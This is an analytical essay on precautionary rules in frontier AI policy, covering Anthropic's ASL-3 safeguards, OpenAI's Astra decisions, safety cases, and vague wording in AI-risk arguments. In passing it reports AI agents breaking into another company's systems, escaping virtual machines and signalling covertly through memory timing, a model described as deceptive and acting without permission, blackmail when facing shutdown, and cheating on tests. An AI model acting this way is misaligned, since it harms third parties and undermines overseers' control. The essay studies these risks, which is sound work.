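Under this rule, a developer whose tests are inconclusive may release the model with filters. To leave the filters off, it has to show that the model is well below the threshold. The rule is more cautious than waiting for critics to prove the danger, but less cautious than a strict reading of the Wingspread Statement.

Like the developers' rule, Manson's catastrophe principle required only that a harm be possible, but it would have stopped almost everything. The developers' rule avoids that result partly because its remedy is mild and partly because a developer can escape the remedy by producing evidence. Anthropic concluded from its tests that Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the predecessor of Claude Opus 4, was far enough below the weapons threshold to rule the danger out by the company's own standard of proof, and released it with ordinary protections.

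The rule also gives developers a reason to run better tests. If unclear results oblige a company to pay for filters that annoy some of its customers, it might save money by running a better trial. It would gain little from a clearer result if it were allowed to do nothing until someone proved the danger. But the incentive works only if the company is strict about what its tests have excluded, because a lax company could save even more by declaring the danger ruled out without a better trial.

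### Claude Opus 4

Anthropic decided to give its next leading model stronger protection before it knew how capable the model would be. Its *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) explains that Claude 3.7 Sonnet had already improved on some tasks that stand in for weapons work, so a later model might soon reach the capability threshold for that protection. The company wanted the safeguards ready before it needed them and wanted to start learning from their faults, and both reasons would hold even if the new model proved harmless.

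Tests of Claude Opus 4 then gave Anthropic more cause for concern. The company's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) describes trials in which people had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. Those who could use the model without its safeguards made substantially fewer critical errors than those who had only the internet.

Making a weapon takes much more than a written plan. In 2024 Anthropic had also run a laboratory trial of basic procedures with eight people, and saw no sign that an earlier Claude model helped. But everyone did surprisingly well, including the people who had only the internet. This weakened the reassuring theory that novices lack the practical skill to get anywhere in a laboratory, however good their instructions are.

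Anthropic released the model under AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), its stronger set of safeguards. Separate language models read users' questions and the answers as they appear, and block a narrow range of material that at first covered only biological weapons. The filters were meant to stop the long series of exchanges that a novice would need to make a weapon, rather than to hide single facts that anyone can look up, such as the formula for the nerve agent sarin. Anthropic paid outsiders to look for ways around the filters. It exempted some vetted users, since legitimate scientists also ask about dangerous organisms. It also introduced more than 100 security controls to protect the model's weights. These include limits on how fast data can leave its systems, which would slow a thief down because the weights are a very large file.

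Four months after the release, Anthropic still called the safeguards precautionary. It also acknowledged that its staff disagreed about how large the risk was and whether they could meaningfully estimate it. The company had reserved the right to remove the safeguards if further testing showed that the model was below the threshold.

### What the laboratory trial left open

Anthropic hoped that a larger laboratory trial would help, and co-sponsored the trial of novices by Hong and colleagues through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. Claude Opus 4 was one of the models in the trial.

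The trial found no significant benefit from AI, but it was too small to rule out a substantial one. The researchers had planned it on the assumption that 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the AI group would finish the core tasks. So few people did that, by the researchers' later calculation, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling.

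The trial did not confirm the danger either. The clearest sign of a benefit was in growing human cells, where 69% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55% of the internet group. That difference just missed the usual standard of statistical significance. From the pooled results, the researchers estimated a probability of about 86% that AI helps at all with a typical task. But a small benefit would not meet Anthropic's threshold, which requires "significant" help.

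Whether the trial rules out the danger depends on how much help a model must give to cross the threshold, and Anthropic's threshold does not specify a number. The pooled range ends at 2.62, so for the models in the trial it would rule out a fivefold increase in the chance of success at a typical laboratory task, but not a doubling.

The trial also covered only part of the work of making a weapon. Participants had a fully equipped laboratory, and the researchers supplied the materials and divided the work into separate tasks. A real attacker would have to find premises, buy equipment without attracting attention and join the steps together. AI might help a great deal with those problems, or most novices might fail to solve them however much help they had.

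The result is even less informative about the models of 2026. Participants used models such as Claude Opus 4, Google's Gemini 2.5 and OpenAI's o3 for most of the eight weeks, and got GPT-5 only for the last two. Those models often gave wrong DNA sequences and recommended the wrong materials, which held people back in the cloning task. Hong and colleagues note that newer systems built for biology make fewer such errors. Participants could probably also have got more out of the models they had. Two in five never uploaded a picture for the AI to examine, and both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource. The researchers therefore warn against treating their result as an estimate of the worst a leading model could do.

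The trial's results appeared six months after the last laboratory session. Developers release new models faster than that, so they will usually have to decide about a model before anyone can finish such a trial on it. If the rule required this kind of evidence, it would rarely apply in time.

### OpenAI's ratings, from biology to cyber attacks

OpenAI made a similar decision in July 2025 about ChatGPT agent, a system that browses the web and operates a computer for its user. The company said it had no definitive evidence that the system could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm, but it treated the system as High in biology and released it with extra safeguards. The laboratory trial that summer used other OpenAI models and did not settle whether ChatGPT agent could give a novice such help.

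In February 2026, GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model, became the first that OpenAI treated as High in cyber security, again as a precaution. The company strengthened its safeguards with each later release, up to GPT-5.6 Sol, which it also placed at High.

On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out the Critical level for Astra, a model it was still developing. It had reached that conclusion the night before, based on preliminary tests and expert opinion. OpenAI did not yet know whether Astra could break into many well-protected systems without human help.

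This time the rule affected development as well as release. Filters on a finished product can stop customers from misusing it, but they don't help if a model breaks out of the developer's own computers during training. OpenAI introduced stricter isolation for Astra and monitored all of the model's tool use. It paused any internal work on Astra that did not yet meet the new security requirements and let the rest continue. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that the company would slow Astra's development until it had the right safeguards.

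OpenAI also took precautions more burdensome than a filter. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, published on 18 August 2026, disclosed that the company had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. In this stage of training, a model practises tasks and gets rewards for success. OpenAI's largest planned training run was still on hold. The company estimated that its new monitoring used roughly 20% as much computing power as running the monitored models.

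On 1 September, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* (2026) that Astra did meet the Critical threshold. The model had scored 100% on a public test of turning known software flaws into working attacks. The testers worried that it might have seen the answers in training, so they built another test from 20 newer flaws in a widely used piece of browser software. On that test, Astra did much better than GPT-5.6 Sol and also found and used two unreported flaws. In expert-led tests, it broke out of a well-protected browser and took control of the computer running it.

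So the company's doubt on 7 August was justified, and it would have lost more than three weeks of protection by waiting for proof. This is the only one of the four cases in which later evidence showed that the model had reached the relevant threshold. That evidence doesn't show that Astra would have harmed anyone without the pause, because the threshold is defined by what a model can do. An attack also requires a user who wants to carry one out or a model that acts without permission.

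OpenAI's own systems had already produced an example of the second kind. In July, OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of its agents, AI systems that carry out long tasks on their own, when they broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Astra was not involved, and OpenAI had not placed any earlier model at the Critical level, the only level at which the framework explicitly required safeguards during development. A threshold can therefore be too high or too narrow even if the developer tests against it conscientiously. In its August statement, OpenAI conceded that it needed a broader approach than the current framework and gave the break-in as one of its reasons for pausing.

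### Whether the safeguards are good enough

Once a developer decides that a model needs safeguards, it has to judge whether the ones it has built are sufficient. When OpenAI tested whether its models could be tricked into helping with cyber attacks, Astra refused 91.5% of forbidden requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. This large improvement does not obviously make a Critical model safe to release. If each attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of success, an attacker would have a 59% chance of getting through at least once in ten tries. Real attempts are not independent, and OpenAI also uses filters outside the model and watches for suspicious accounts, so the real figure could be much lower. OpenAI judged the whole set of safeguards sufficient and released Astra in September, initially limiting its most advanced hacking abilities to a small group.

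Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the company decides whether the evidence is good enough to release a model, even though it will profit from the release. A group of its leaders recommends which safeguards the model needs, the company's leadership can accept or reject the advice, and a committee of the board oversees the decision. OpenAI promised to let government agencies and outside safety organisations test Astra, but it did not need anyone outside the company to agree to the release.

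The policies differ over what should happen if the safeguards are inadequate. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a review of several policies by METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, describes conditions under which the developers would halt development or release. In 2025 Anthropic described its policy as a commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless its safeguards kept the risk at an acceptable level. It rewrote the policy in February 2026. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026), Anthropic dropped the pledge to pause if its safeguards were inadequate, and would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

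That change removed the part of the rule that is hardest to follow. A developer with cheap, effective filters can "add safeguards until you can rule the danger out" without much sacrifice. The promise to stop matters when no available safeguard is good enough, which is also when competition makes stopping hardest. OpenAI still promised in September 2026 that it would "slow or stop" work on systems it could not sufficiently safeguard.

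The companies' actions that autumn only loosely matched their written promises. OpenAI paused training on its most capable models in September, after an agent got around its internet restrictions and queried a public chatbot. It also cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, quotes the company's head of safety systems as saying that the new model was more deceptive than its predecessor and more inclined to proceed without permission. OpenAI did not need a precautionary principle to make that decision, because the tests had found a fault. Anthropic had dropped its pledge but still delayed the initial training of new advanced models by six weeks. It said the delay was unrelated to any safety incident, according to the Greek technology site InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη*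 (2026). A company can pause without having promised to, but outsiders then have no commitment to hold it to if it decides to continue.

### Safety cases

On 28 September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed a stricter burden of proof, under which developers would have to complete "structured safety documentation" before continuing any reinforcement learning run on a leading model. Ideally, this documentation would be as good as a safety case, which the company called an aspiration rather than something it could already produce.

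Safety cases come from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines them as structured, defensible arguments that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) had already argued that AI developers should be able to explain why they think their systems are safe enough to develop or deploy.

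Safety cases differ most clearly from the threshold rule when the evidence is inconclusive. Under the threshold rule, a developer that cannot tell whether its model helps novices adds filters and releases it. A developer that had to make a safety case would also have to argue that the filters stop nearly everyone who might misuse the model, that a thief could not easily steal an unfiltered copy, and that the company would notice if either defence failed. If those arguments were strong enough, it could release the model without proving it harmless, but otherwise it would have to delay the release.

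OpenAI's proposal includes ways to stop the team that wants to train a model from approving its own case for doing so. Bu Shuqing (卜淑情) describes them in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, an article for a Chinese financial news site. A colleague from outside the team looks for weaknesses in the case and writes a dissenting report, which the team has to answer. Senior leaders, including the heads of research and safety and the chief scientist, then review the case, and any one of them can veto the run. Auditors get enough access to check the claims. If someone later finds a problem that might invalidate the case, such as a new security flaw, the company must be ready to pause every run that relies on that case.

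These are real constraints, and giving each reviewer a veto makes it harder for an enthusiastic majority to get its way. But the reviewers with a veto all work for OpenAI. The Indian Express's *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* also reports that the guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, not the later use of a model inside or outside the company.

The guidelines also address Danaher's worry that a clever system might behave well only because it knows it is being tested. OpenAI wants developers to track whether models recognise tests, and to stop training when that awareness reaches set levels. OpenAI relies on containment as well as good behaviour. Engadget's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training* reports that the company cut its models off from the internet when it restarted its most advanced training on 1 October. OpenAI then had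 its own AI agents attack the new barriers. They found ways out of the virtual machines meant to contain them, and a way to pass messages by timing how fast a processor's memory responded. OpenAI repaired the flaws in the virtual machines and added monitoring for attempts to collaborate. A safety case written before those attacks would have made a false claim about containment. That is a good reason to have someone try to refute a safety case, and to be modest about any case that has survived.

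OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) reports that by 18 November the company had introduced safety cases and begun requiring a safety review before a model could move from research to employee use, and another before public use. The company acknowledged that these requirements slowed its releases.

On 30 November, OpenAI leaders Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed something similar for the whole industry in *People must remain in control of the future*. Under these shared standards, a developer would have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards each time its models were about to pass a defined level of capability. For the first level, they suggested focusing on whether people can still monitor what the models do, because OpenAI has found this harder as models improve.

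Everyone would then need the same measure of capability. OpenAI favours perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts the next piece of a text, combined with other tests. But OpenAI's chief scientist accepts that scores are hard to compare between companies and do not reflect the gains a model makes by reasoning step by step, according to InfoCom, which cites the news site TechCrunch. OpenAI's published scores came from its internal code, so outsiders could not check them. The proposal also left open who would enforce the limits. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic were planning a joint standards body for early 2027, but until it or a government takes on enforcement, each developer will continue to judge its own proof.

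## Vague words in the premises

A developer that judges its own proof also decides what the words in its policy mean. Anthropic's weapons threshold requires "significant" help and OpenAI's requires "meaningful" help, but neither company attaches a number. Many arguments about AI risk also leave their amounts unstated, and readers supply whatever amounts suit each step. The argument can then look valid even though no single set of amounts would make every step work.

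Most of the trouble comes from fuzzy quantifiers and vague probability words. Fuzzy quantifiers, such as "most", "many" or "few", express an amount or frequency without a fixed value, and vague probability words, such as "may", "significant chance" or "cannot be ruled out", do the same for likelihood. Someone could check the claim "Most AI models refuse to help with weapons" by testing the models and counting how many refuse, because it describes a group. "This model may help a novice" can't be checked that way because it describes a single case.

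Even if most models are harmless, we can infer that the next one probably is too only if it is typical. Developers worry about their newest model because it can do things the others can't, so it may not be typical.

### "Most" as a matter of degree

People often leave out the quantifier. In *A Computational Theory of Dispositions* (1984), Lotfi Zadeh, the computer scientist who founded fuzzy logic, gives the example "birds can fly", which listeners understand as "most birds can fly". He treated "most" as a scale that gives every proportion a score from 0 to 1 for how well it fits the word. On one person's scale, 55% might score 0.1, 75% might score 0.7 and 95% might score 1. To judge the claim that most people who overeat are obese, you would find the proportion of overeaters who are obese and look up its score. Zadeh also treated the categories as matters of degree, since a person can overeat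 a little or a lot.

A scale is closer to how people use the word "most" than a rule that it means "more than half". Two people can draw the scale differently, so it doesn't settle disagreements, but they can at least see where they differ.

Zadeh was also careful about what follows from "most". If most students are undergraduates and most undergraduates are young, he concluded only that "most squared" of the students are young, meaning the product of the two proportions. If both are 80%, at least 64% of the students are young. Even this weaker conclusion assumes that every undergraduate is a student. Without a condition of that kind, there might be no young students at all.

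### Why "most A are B" and "most B are C" prove nothing about A

Suppose there are 100 A, of which 90 are B, and 1,000 B, of which 910 are C. Then 90% of A are B and 91% of B are C, and both shares clearly count as "most". But the 90 B that are not C could be the same 90 that are A, and the other ten A need not be C either. So it is possible that no A is C.

All penguins are birds and most birds can fly, but no penguin can. More generally, Pfeifer (2019) points out in *Probability Logic* that even if we know the probability of B given A and the probability of C given B, the probability of C given A can still be anywhere between 0 and 1.

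The missing information is how large a part of B the A make up. Pereira-Fariña, Díaz-Hermida and Bugarín (2013), in *On the analysis of set-based fuzzy quantified reasoning using classical syllogistics*, set out a formula for the smallest share of A that must be C:

P(B given A) × [1 − P(not C given B) ÷ P(A given B)], or zero if the bracket is negative.

In the example with 1,000 B, the A make up 9% of B, and 9% of B are not C, so the bracket is zero. Pereira-Fariña and colleagues also give a case in which the inference works. If at least 85% of students are young, at least 25% of young people are students, and at least 90% of young people are single, then at least 0.85 × (1 − 0.10 ÷ 0.25), or 51%, of students are single. At most 10% of young people are not single, which is too few to include all the young students.

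Usually nobody knows these proportions, and it is simpler to repair the second premise. Instead of asking how many B are C, ask how many of the A that are B are also C:

P(B and C given A) = P(B given A) × P(C given A and B).

If 90% of A are B, and 91% of those are C, then 81.9% of A are both B and C. The remaining 10% of A might or might not be C, so between 81.9% and 91.9% of A are C. *A Symbolic Approach to Reasoning with Linguistic Quantifiers* (2013) works out a version of this rule for "most" and finds that the guaranteed minimum falls when the premises are combined. Seven such steps at 90% each guarantee only 48%.

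People seem to make this repair without noticing. In experiments Pfeifer reports, participants who saw the faulty form apparently read its second premise as being about the A that are B. This is sensible in conversation, because someone discussing students who says that most undergraduates are young presumably means the undergraduates among those students. In a written argument it can do harm, because the author has evidence only about B in general and the reader supplies a stronger premise that nobody has defended.

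### Power-seeking and diagnostic dilution

One argument is that most advanced AIs will pursue goals, most things that pursue goals seek power, and so most advanced AIs will seek power. The second premise is usually supported by instrumental convergence, the thesis that agents with very different goals will find the same means useful, such as money, resources and not being switched off. But "things that pursue goals" covers every imaginable agent, and the AIs that companies build might be a small and unusual part of that group.

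The repaired argument depends on what share of the advanced AIs that pursue goals will seek power. If 90% of advanced AIs pursue goals and half of those seek power, 45% of advanced AIs do both. If only 5% of the AIs that pursue goals seek power, the figure falls to 4.5%. Evidence about how companies train their systems is more directly relevant to this share than a thesis about agents in general.

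*MIRI’s “The Problem” hinges on diagnostic dilution* makes this kind of complaint against the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American organisation that expects superintelligence to destroy humanity unless developers stop. Diagnostic dilution means replacing a specific description with a vaguer one, then drawing a conclusion that follows only from the vaguer one. The essay illustrates this with a faulty estimate of how many children a stranger has. The answer is a whole number that fits into 32 bits of computer memory, and more than 99.9% of such numbers are above a million, so the stranger probably has over a million children. The estimate is wrong because it ignores the fact that the number is a count of children.

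The essay then applies the idea to what its author admits is a caricature of the institute's argument. An AI that builds football stadiums would have to manage unreliable suppliers and settle planning disputes, so it would behave as if it had goals. Agents with goals often try to eliminate threats, so the stadium builder probably would too. But when we picture the AI at work, it does plenty of negotiating and budgeting and has no need to eliminate anyone, so the conclusion looks likely only if we ignore what building stadiums involves.

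Several readers objected. One said that stadiums are too easy an example, because people already know how to build them and can split the work into predictable parts, which nobody could do for a task like eliminating all diseases. Another pointed out that developers are bad at giving an AI exactly the goal they intend, and if it ended up wanting to maximise a stadium's income for ever, taking over the world economy might look like a good plan. Both objections may be right, but they add premises about the AIs people might build, and the essay's main point was that anyone who relies on such premises should state them.

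A third reader defended the vaguer description mathematically. Suppose that 95% of goal-pursuers seek power, but only half of the AIs that carry out long tasks do. Rearranging the formula from the student example shows that those AIs can make up at most 10% of goal-pursuers, since otherwise the ones that don't seek power would exceed the 5% of exceptions. The reader thought that such AIs were the standard example of goal-pursuers rather than a rare kind, so the vaguer description should not mislead much. The author answered that the instrumental convergence thesis is about an enormous imaginary class of agents, in which any particular way of completing a task is a tiny part. The reader and the author were applying "most" to different populations, and nobody can count either one.

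The essay also weighs evidence about real systems. In tests by Anthropic, models told to pursue their goal above all else fairly often chose blackmail when faced with shutdown. On the other hand, the author had seen coding assistants cheat on tests, but never try to talk a user into setting an easier task. After the essay was written, OpenAI's agents broke into another company's systems during an evaluation in July 2026, which makes the author's experience seem less reassuring. Incidents like that are the right kind of evidence for the repaired premise, though one incident is not enough to estimate a percentage.

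### Counting possible minds

Counting arguments are explicitly about an imaginary population. In a report on schemers, AIs that might behave well in training in order to gain power later, the researcher Joe Carlsmith observed that a schemer could have almost any long-term goal and still do well in training, while a non-schemer needs a fairly specific goal. In that sense there are "more" schemers, so other things being equal we should expect training to produce one.

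Belrose and Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, reply with a parody. A neural network that has learned to add must answer every sum correctly, but one that has only memorised its examples can give any answer to new sums. Far more networks are of the second kind, so by this reasoning training should produce networks that fail on new sums. In one experiment, researchers trained a network on 992 of 100 million possible addition problems. Almost every function that fits those 992 examples gets the other sums wrong, but the network learned to answer problems it had not seen.

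Networks that fail in this way exist. In another experiment, researchers rewarded networks for doing badly on new data. These networks were nearly perfect on their training examples but scored below 53% on new ones, where guessing would score 50%. Networks trained in the ordinary way scored 98.5% on new examples.

Belrose and Pope blame the principle of indifference, the rule that possibilities deserve equal probability when we have no reason to favour any of them. The answer it gives depends on how we divide up the possibilities. A later essay, *counting arguments in ai safety*, illustrates this with Bertrand's paradox. Suppose an equilateral triangle sits inside a circle with its corners on the edge, and we draw a straight line across the circle at random. The chance that the line is longer than a side of the triangle is one third if we choose the line's two ends at random, one half if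 we choose a random point along a radius and draw the line at right angles to it, and one quarter if we choose the line's midpoint at random inside the circle. Neither "at random" nor "most possible goals" has a definite meaning until someone specifies a method.

One reader of that essay conceded that there is no uniquely correct way to measure the space of goals, but argued that almost any natural way would give friendly goals a tiny share. The essay's author replied that hardly any of the DNA sequences that would produce something at least as clever as a mouse would produce legs, yet it turned out not to be hard for a selection process to favour legs. Nobody knows how hard it is to find a training process that favours friendliness. The reader agreed that the main task is to find out how training changes the initial odds, and the author agreed that counting goals gives some evidence.

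That seems a better conclusion than "no evidence". The parody shows that counting can mislead badly when we know little about the selection process. It doesn't show that schemers are unlikely. A schemer would also do well on new problems, so a process that favours networks that generalise won't necessarily exclude it.

Carlsmith prefers a "hazy" version of his argument, which says that there seem to be "lots of ways" to end up with a schemer, so the possibility deserves "substantive weight". Belrose and Pope think this fails for the same reason. The hazy version claims much less, though, and may be all that someone arguing for precaution needs. Whether it is enough depends on how large a "substantive" weight is. A weight of 20% would justify expensive measures against scheming, but one in a million might not justify any.

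### How doubts add up

A valid argument is one whose conclusion must be true if its premises are, but it gives less support when the premises are doubtful. The philosopher Ernest Adams worked out how much doubt can carry over to the conclusion. He and Levine define the uncertainty of a statement as the probability that it is false. The uncertainty of a valid argument's conclusion can never exceed the sum of the uncertainties of its premises. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic and Probability* (2013) credits the original proof of this limit to Patrick Suppes in 1966.

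The conclusion of a valid argument can be false only if at least one premise is false, so the chance that the conclusion is false is never more than the sum of the chances that each premise is false.

The example about biological weapons is an argument with five premises. If each premise in such an argument has a 90% chance of being true, the five uncertainties of 10% add up to 50%, so the argument guarantees its conclusion a probability of only 50%. If each has an 80% chance, which most people would call fairly safe, the uncertainties add up to 100% and the argument doesn't guarantee any probability above zero.

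These figures are lower bounds, not estimates. If the five premises at 90% are independent, the chance that all of them are true is 59%, and if they are either all true or all false, it is 90%. The conclusion may also be true for reasons outside the argument. A developer might be wrong about novices and still be right to add filters, because the filters also stop experts. So a critic who can lower each premise to 80% has shown that the argument doesn't guarantee its conclusion, but hasn't shown that the conclusion is unlikely.

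However, the worst case can happen. In a lottery with 100 tickets and one winner, you can be 99% sure that any particular ticket will lose. Together, the 100 statements "this ticket will lose" imply that every ticket will lose, which is certainly false, so the 1% doubts have added up to 100%.

An uncertain premise adds less uncertainty to a conclusion when another premise can replace it. Suppose a conclusion needs one premise with a 90% chance of being true, and either of two others with an 80% chance each. If it needed all three, its uncertainty could be as high as 50%, the sum of theirs. But it needs only one of the two alternatives, and the chance that both are false is at most 20%. The conclusion's uncertainty is therefore at most 30%. The same reasoning would apply to a developer with two lines of evidence that its model is dangerous, each sufficient on its own.

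Adams's result does not make the faulty argument about "most" valid, because being unsure of a premise is different from knowing that it has exceptions. If you are 90% sure that every A is B, and 90% sure that every B is C, you can be at least 80% sure that every A is C. But if you know for certain that 90% of A are B and 91% of B are C, you may know nothing about whether any A are C. "AIs will probably pursue goals, and goal-pursuers will probably seek power" could be read either way, and it supports the conclusion that AIs will probably seek power only if "probably" expresses uncertainty about a claim that has no exceptions if true.

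### How people read probability words

In 1951 American intelligence analysts reported that a Soviet-backed attack on Yugoslavia that year was "a serious possibility". Sherman Kent, who was in charge of such estimates, recalled in *Words of Estimative Probability* (1964) that a State Department official asked him what the phrase meant. Kent said the odds were about 65 to 35 in favour of an attack, which startled the official, because he and his colleagues had assumed they were much lower. Kent then asked the analysts who had agreed on the wording what odds they had meant, and their answers ranged from 20% to 80%.

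Readers can misinterpret probability words even when their definitions are published. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the United Nations body that reviews climate science, defines "very likely" as a probability above 90% and "very unlikely" as one below 10%. In *The interpretation of IPCC probabilistic statements around the world*, David Budescu and colleagues (2014) asked people in 24 countries what sentences from the panel's reports meant. On average, people interpreted the words as probabilities closer to 50% than the panel intended. Their interpretations were closer to the official definitions when the sentences gave the numbers next to the words.

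Misreadings of this kind are especially bad for rare catastrophes. If an expert writes "very unlikely" and means one in a thousand, a reader who takes it to mean one in five will overestimate the danger 200-fold. Readers make the opposite error with "very likely", taking it to mean a lower probability than the expert intended. A developer who reads that a filter will "very likely" hold and takes this to mean a 70% chance will underestimate how well it works.

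### The vague words in the example argument

Four expressions carry most of the example argument, and each has a reading on which the argument works and one on which it fails.

| Expression | Works if it means | Fails if it means |
|---|---|---|
| The model "may" help | There is evidence that it helps, enough to make the chance about 1 in 10 | Nobody has shown that it is impossible |
| "Substantial" help | Ten times as many novices could make a weapon | Novices write better plans, but hardly any more of them could succeed |
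| "Cannot rule out" | Tests that would have cleared most harmless models did not clear this one | No test could clear any model |
| Safeguards cost "little" | Little compared with the harm they can be expected to prevent | Little compared with a full-scale attack, however improbable |

"Substantial" is ambiguous because people can apply it to different things. With Claude Opus 4, people made substantially fewer errors in their written plans, but that doesn't mean that substantially more of them could carry out an attack. A large relative increase may also be tiny in absolute terms. If a novice's chance of success doubles from one in a million to two in a million, the novice will still almost certainly fail.

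What counts as "little" depends on the comparison. Filters that cost little compared with a full-scale attack can still cost more than they save on average if the attack is improbable enough.

The argument depends most on the phrase "cannot rule out". How informative the phrase is depends on what the tests would have shown for a harmless model. Suppose a developer thinks there is a 10% chance that its model is dangerous. If its tests clear 80% of harmless models and 20% of dangerous ones, then failing to clear this model raises the probability to about 31%. If the tests never clear any model, the probability stays at 10%. Anthropic's tests had cleared Claude 3.7 Sonnet, so their failure to clear Claude Opus 4 was somewhat informative.

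The phrase "cannot rule out" changes meaning between premises 3 and 5. In premise 3, the developer cannot rule out that its model helps novices. If this means only that nobody has excluded the possibility, an inconclusive trial is enough to establish the premise. In premise 5, one should act as if a catastrophic harm is real when it is easy to guard against and nobody can rule it out. This is attractive if "cannot rule out" means that the harm is likely enough to act on, but on the weaker meaning the premise would require the homeowner to insure against meteorites.

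If both premises use the weak meaning ("not excluded"), premise 3 is true but premise 5 is hard to believe. If both use the strong meaning ("likely enough to act on"), premise 5 is almost trivial, but premise 3 needs evidence about how likely the danger is. The argument seems to avoid both problems only if the reader switches from the weak meaning to the strong one without noticing. "May" in premise 1 makes this easier because it can express either meaning.

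Opponents of precaution can make the opposite inference, from "no statistically significant benefit" in the laboratory trial to "no benefit". A result is statistically significant if chance alone would rarely produce it, and a trial can fail to meet that standard even when the benefit is real.

### A threshold that nobody can apply

A rule that requires action above a certain probability may be useless if nobody can tell whether a case is above it. McClelland (2026), in *How to Navigate Uncertainty About AI Consciousness*, describes such a problem in deciding whether AIs can suffer. People who favour precaution want protections that require little sacrifice for any AI with a significant probability of being sentient, meaning that it has experiences that feel good or bad. The philosopher Jonathan Birch declines to put a number on "significant" and instead asks whether the chance would be "irresponsible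 to ignore".

McClelland objects that any estimate of this chance has a wide margin of error. Experts disagree about what counts as a sign of consciousness, how much weight each sign deserves, and whether signs that work for animals apply to machines. We can't apply the principle with confidence if we're unsure which side of the threshold an AI is on. He doubts that better tests will help much, because he thinks consciousness resists scientific study.

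Another difficulty with Birch's phrase is that anyone who calls a chance "irresponsible to ignore" is already saying that we should act on it. People who disagree about whether to protect an AI will therefore disagree about whether the phrase applies, for the same reasons.

Some people propose a stricter rule that seems to avoid estimates: never build an AI unless we are certain that it won't be conscious. McClelland thinks this only shifts the problem to deciding which AIs the rule covers. People disagree about that because some confidently deny that today's language models are conscious, while others think it is uncertain.

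His objection is strongest when estimates fall on both sides of the threshold. If informed people put the chance of sentience anywhere from 1% to 30%, they will disagree about whether it exceeds a threshold of 5%, but they will agree that it exceeds a threshold of 0.1%. The principle can therefore still work for some AIs, provided that somebody gives a number for the threshold so that people can tell which cases are clear.

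McClelland's solution is to ask the easier question of whether an AI has states that *would* feel good or bad if it were conscious. Researchers could investigate this without first deciding whether the AI is conscious, just as we can be sure that sharks don't experience colour, conscious or not, because they lack the cells needed to tell colours apart. If an AI has no such states, it can't suffer and needs no protection. If it probably has some, whether it can suffer depends on whether it is conscious, which we don't know, so he recommends not building such AIs. He accepts that his question is hard too, since a language model may only be imitating the feelings it has read about, but he expects research to make progress on it.

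### When vague premises are enough

Vague premises are good enough when every reasonable reading of them supports the conclusion, so it would be unreasonable to demand a number for every word. If a doctor says that an operation is risky and that your rash will probably clear up without it, you don't need to know whether "risky" means a 1% or a 10% chance of serious harm, because skipping the operation makes sense either way.

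The best defence of the example argument is that people can agree to add the filters without agreeing on what "may" and "substantial" mean, if the filters would be worth their cost even on the weakest reasonable readings of those words. A range of meanings can be enough for a decision, just as a range of probabilities can. The same words give much weaker support to a halt, which costs far more.

The defence works only if each expression keeps the same meaning throughout the argument, which prevents the switch in "cannot rule out", and if the readings are tested in combination. An argument may hold on the weakest reading of either "may" or "substantial" alone, but fail when both words take their weakest reading.

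People may also disagree about which readings are reasonable, but that matters only if it would change the decision. If one person thinks the lowest probability "may" could reasonably mean is 1 in 500 and another thinks it is 1 in 1,000, they don't have to settle the disagreement if the filters are worthwhile at both. They do need some minimum, because at one in ten billion even cheap filters would not be worthwhile.

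## How the conclusion depends on unstated values

A developer can calculate how likely an attack must be for a filter to be worthwhile, but the calculation needs three numbers that the example argument leaves out: what the filter costs, how bad an attack would be, and how much of the risk the filter removes. People who accept the same premises can reach different conclusions because they assume different values for these numbers without saying so.

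### The break-even probability

Let *p* be the probability of the harm if nobody takes precautions, *L* the loss if it happens, *C* the cost of a protective measure, and *r* the share of the risk that the measure removes. Without the measure, the expected loss is *p* × *L*. With it, the developer pays *C* for certain, and the expected loss from the harm falls to (1 − *r*) × *p* × *L*. The measure therefore saves *r* × *p* × *L* on average, and it is worth taking if that is more than *C*. The saving equals the cost at the break-even probability, *p*\*:

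*p*\* = *C* / (*r* × *L*)

If the true probability is above *p*\*, the measure is worth its cost. If it is below, the money would do more good elsewhere.

Here is an invented example. An attack would kill 10,000 people, and each death counts as a loss of $10 million, so *L* is $100 billion. Informed people put the chance of an attack anywhere between 0.02% and 5%. The developer is considering three measures that would each halve the risk, so *r* × *L* is $50 billion for each one.

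- A safeguard costs $5 million, so its break-even probability is 0.01%. Even at 0.02%, the bottom of the range, it saves $10 million on average. The developer should add it whatever the true figure is.
- A halt costs $5 billion, so its break-even probability is 10%. At 5%, the top of the range, it saves only $2.5 billion on average, so it isn't worth its cost anywhere in the range.
- A delay costs $50 million, so its break-even probability is 0.1%, which is inside the range. At 0.02% the developer would lose $40 million on balance by delaying, and at 5% it would gain $2.45 billion.

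The developer can decide about the safeguard and the halt without a better estimate of the probability. Only the decision about the delay requires one, and nobody can supply it.

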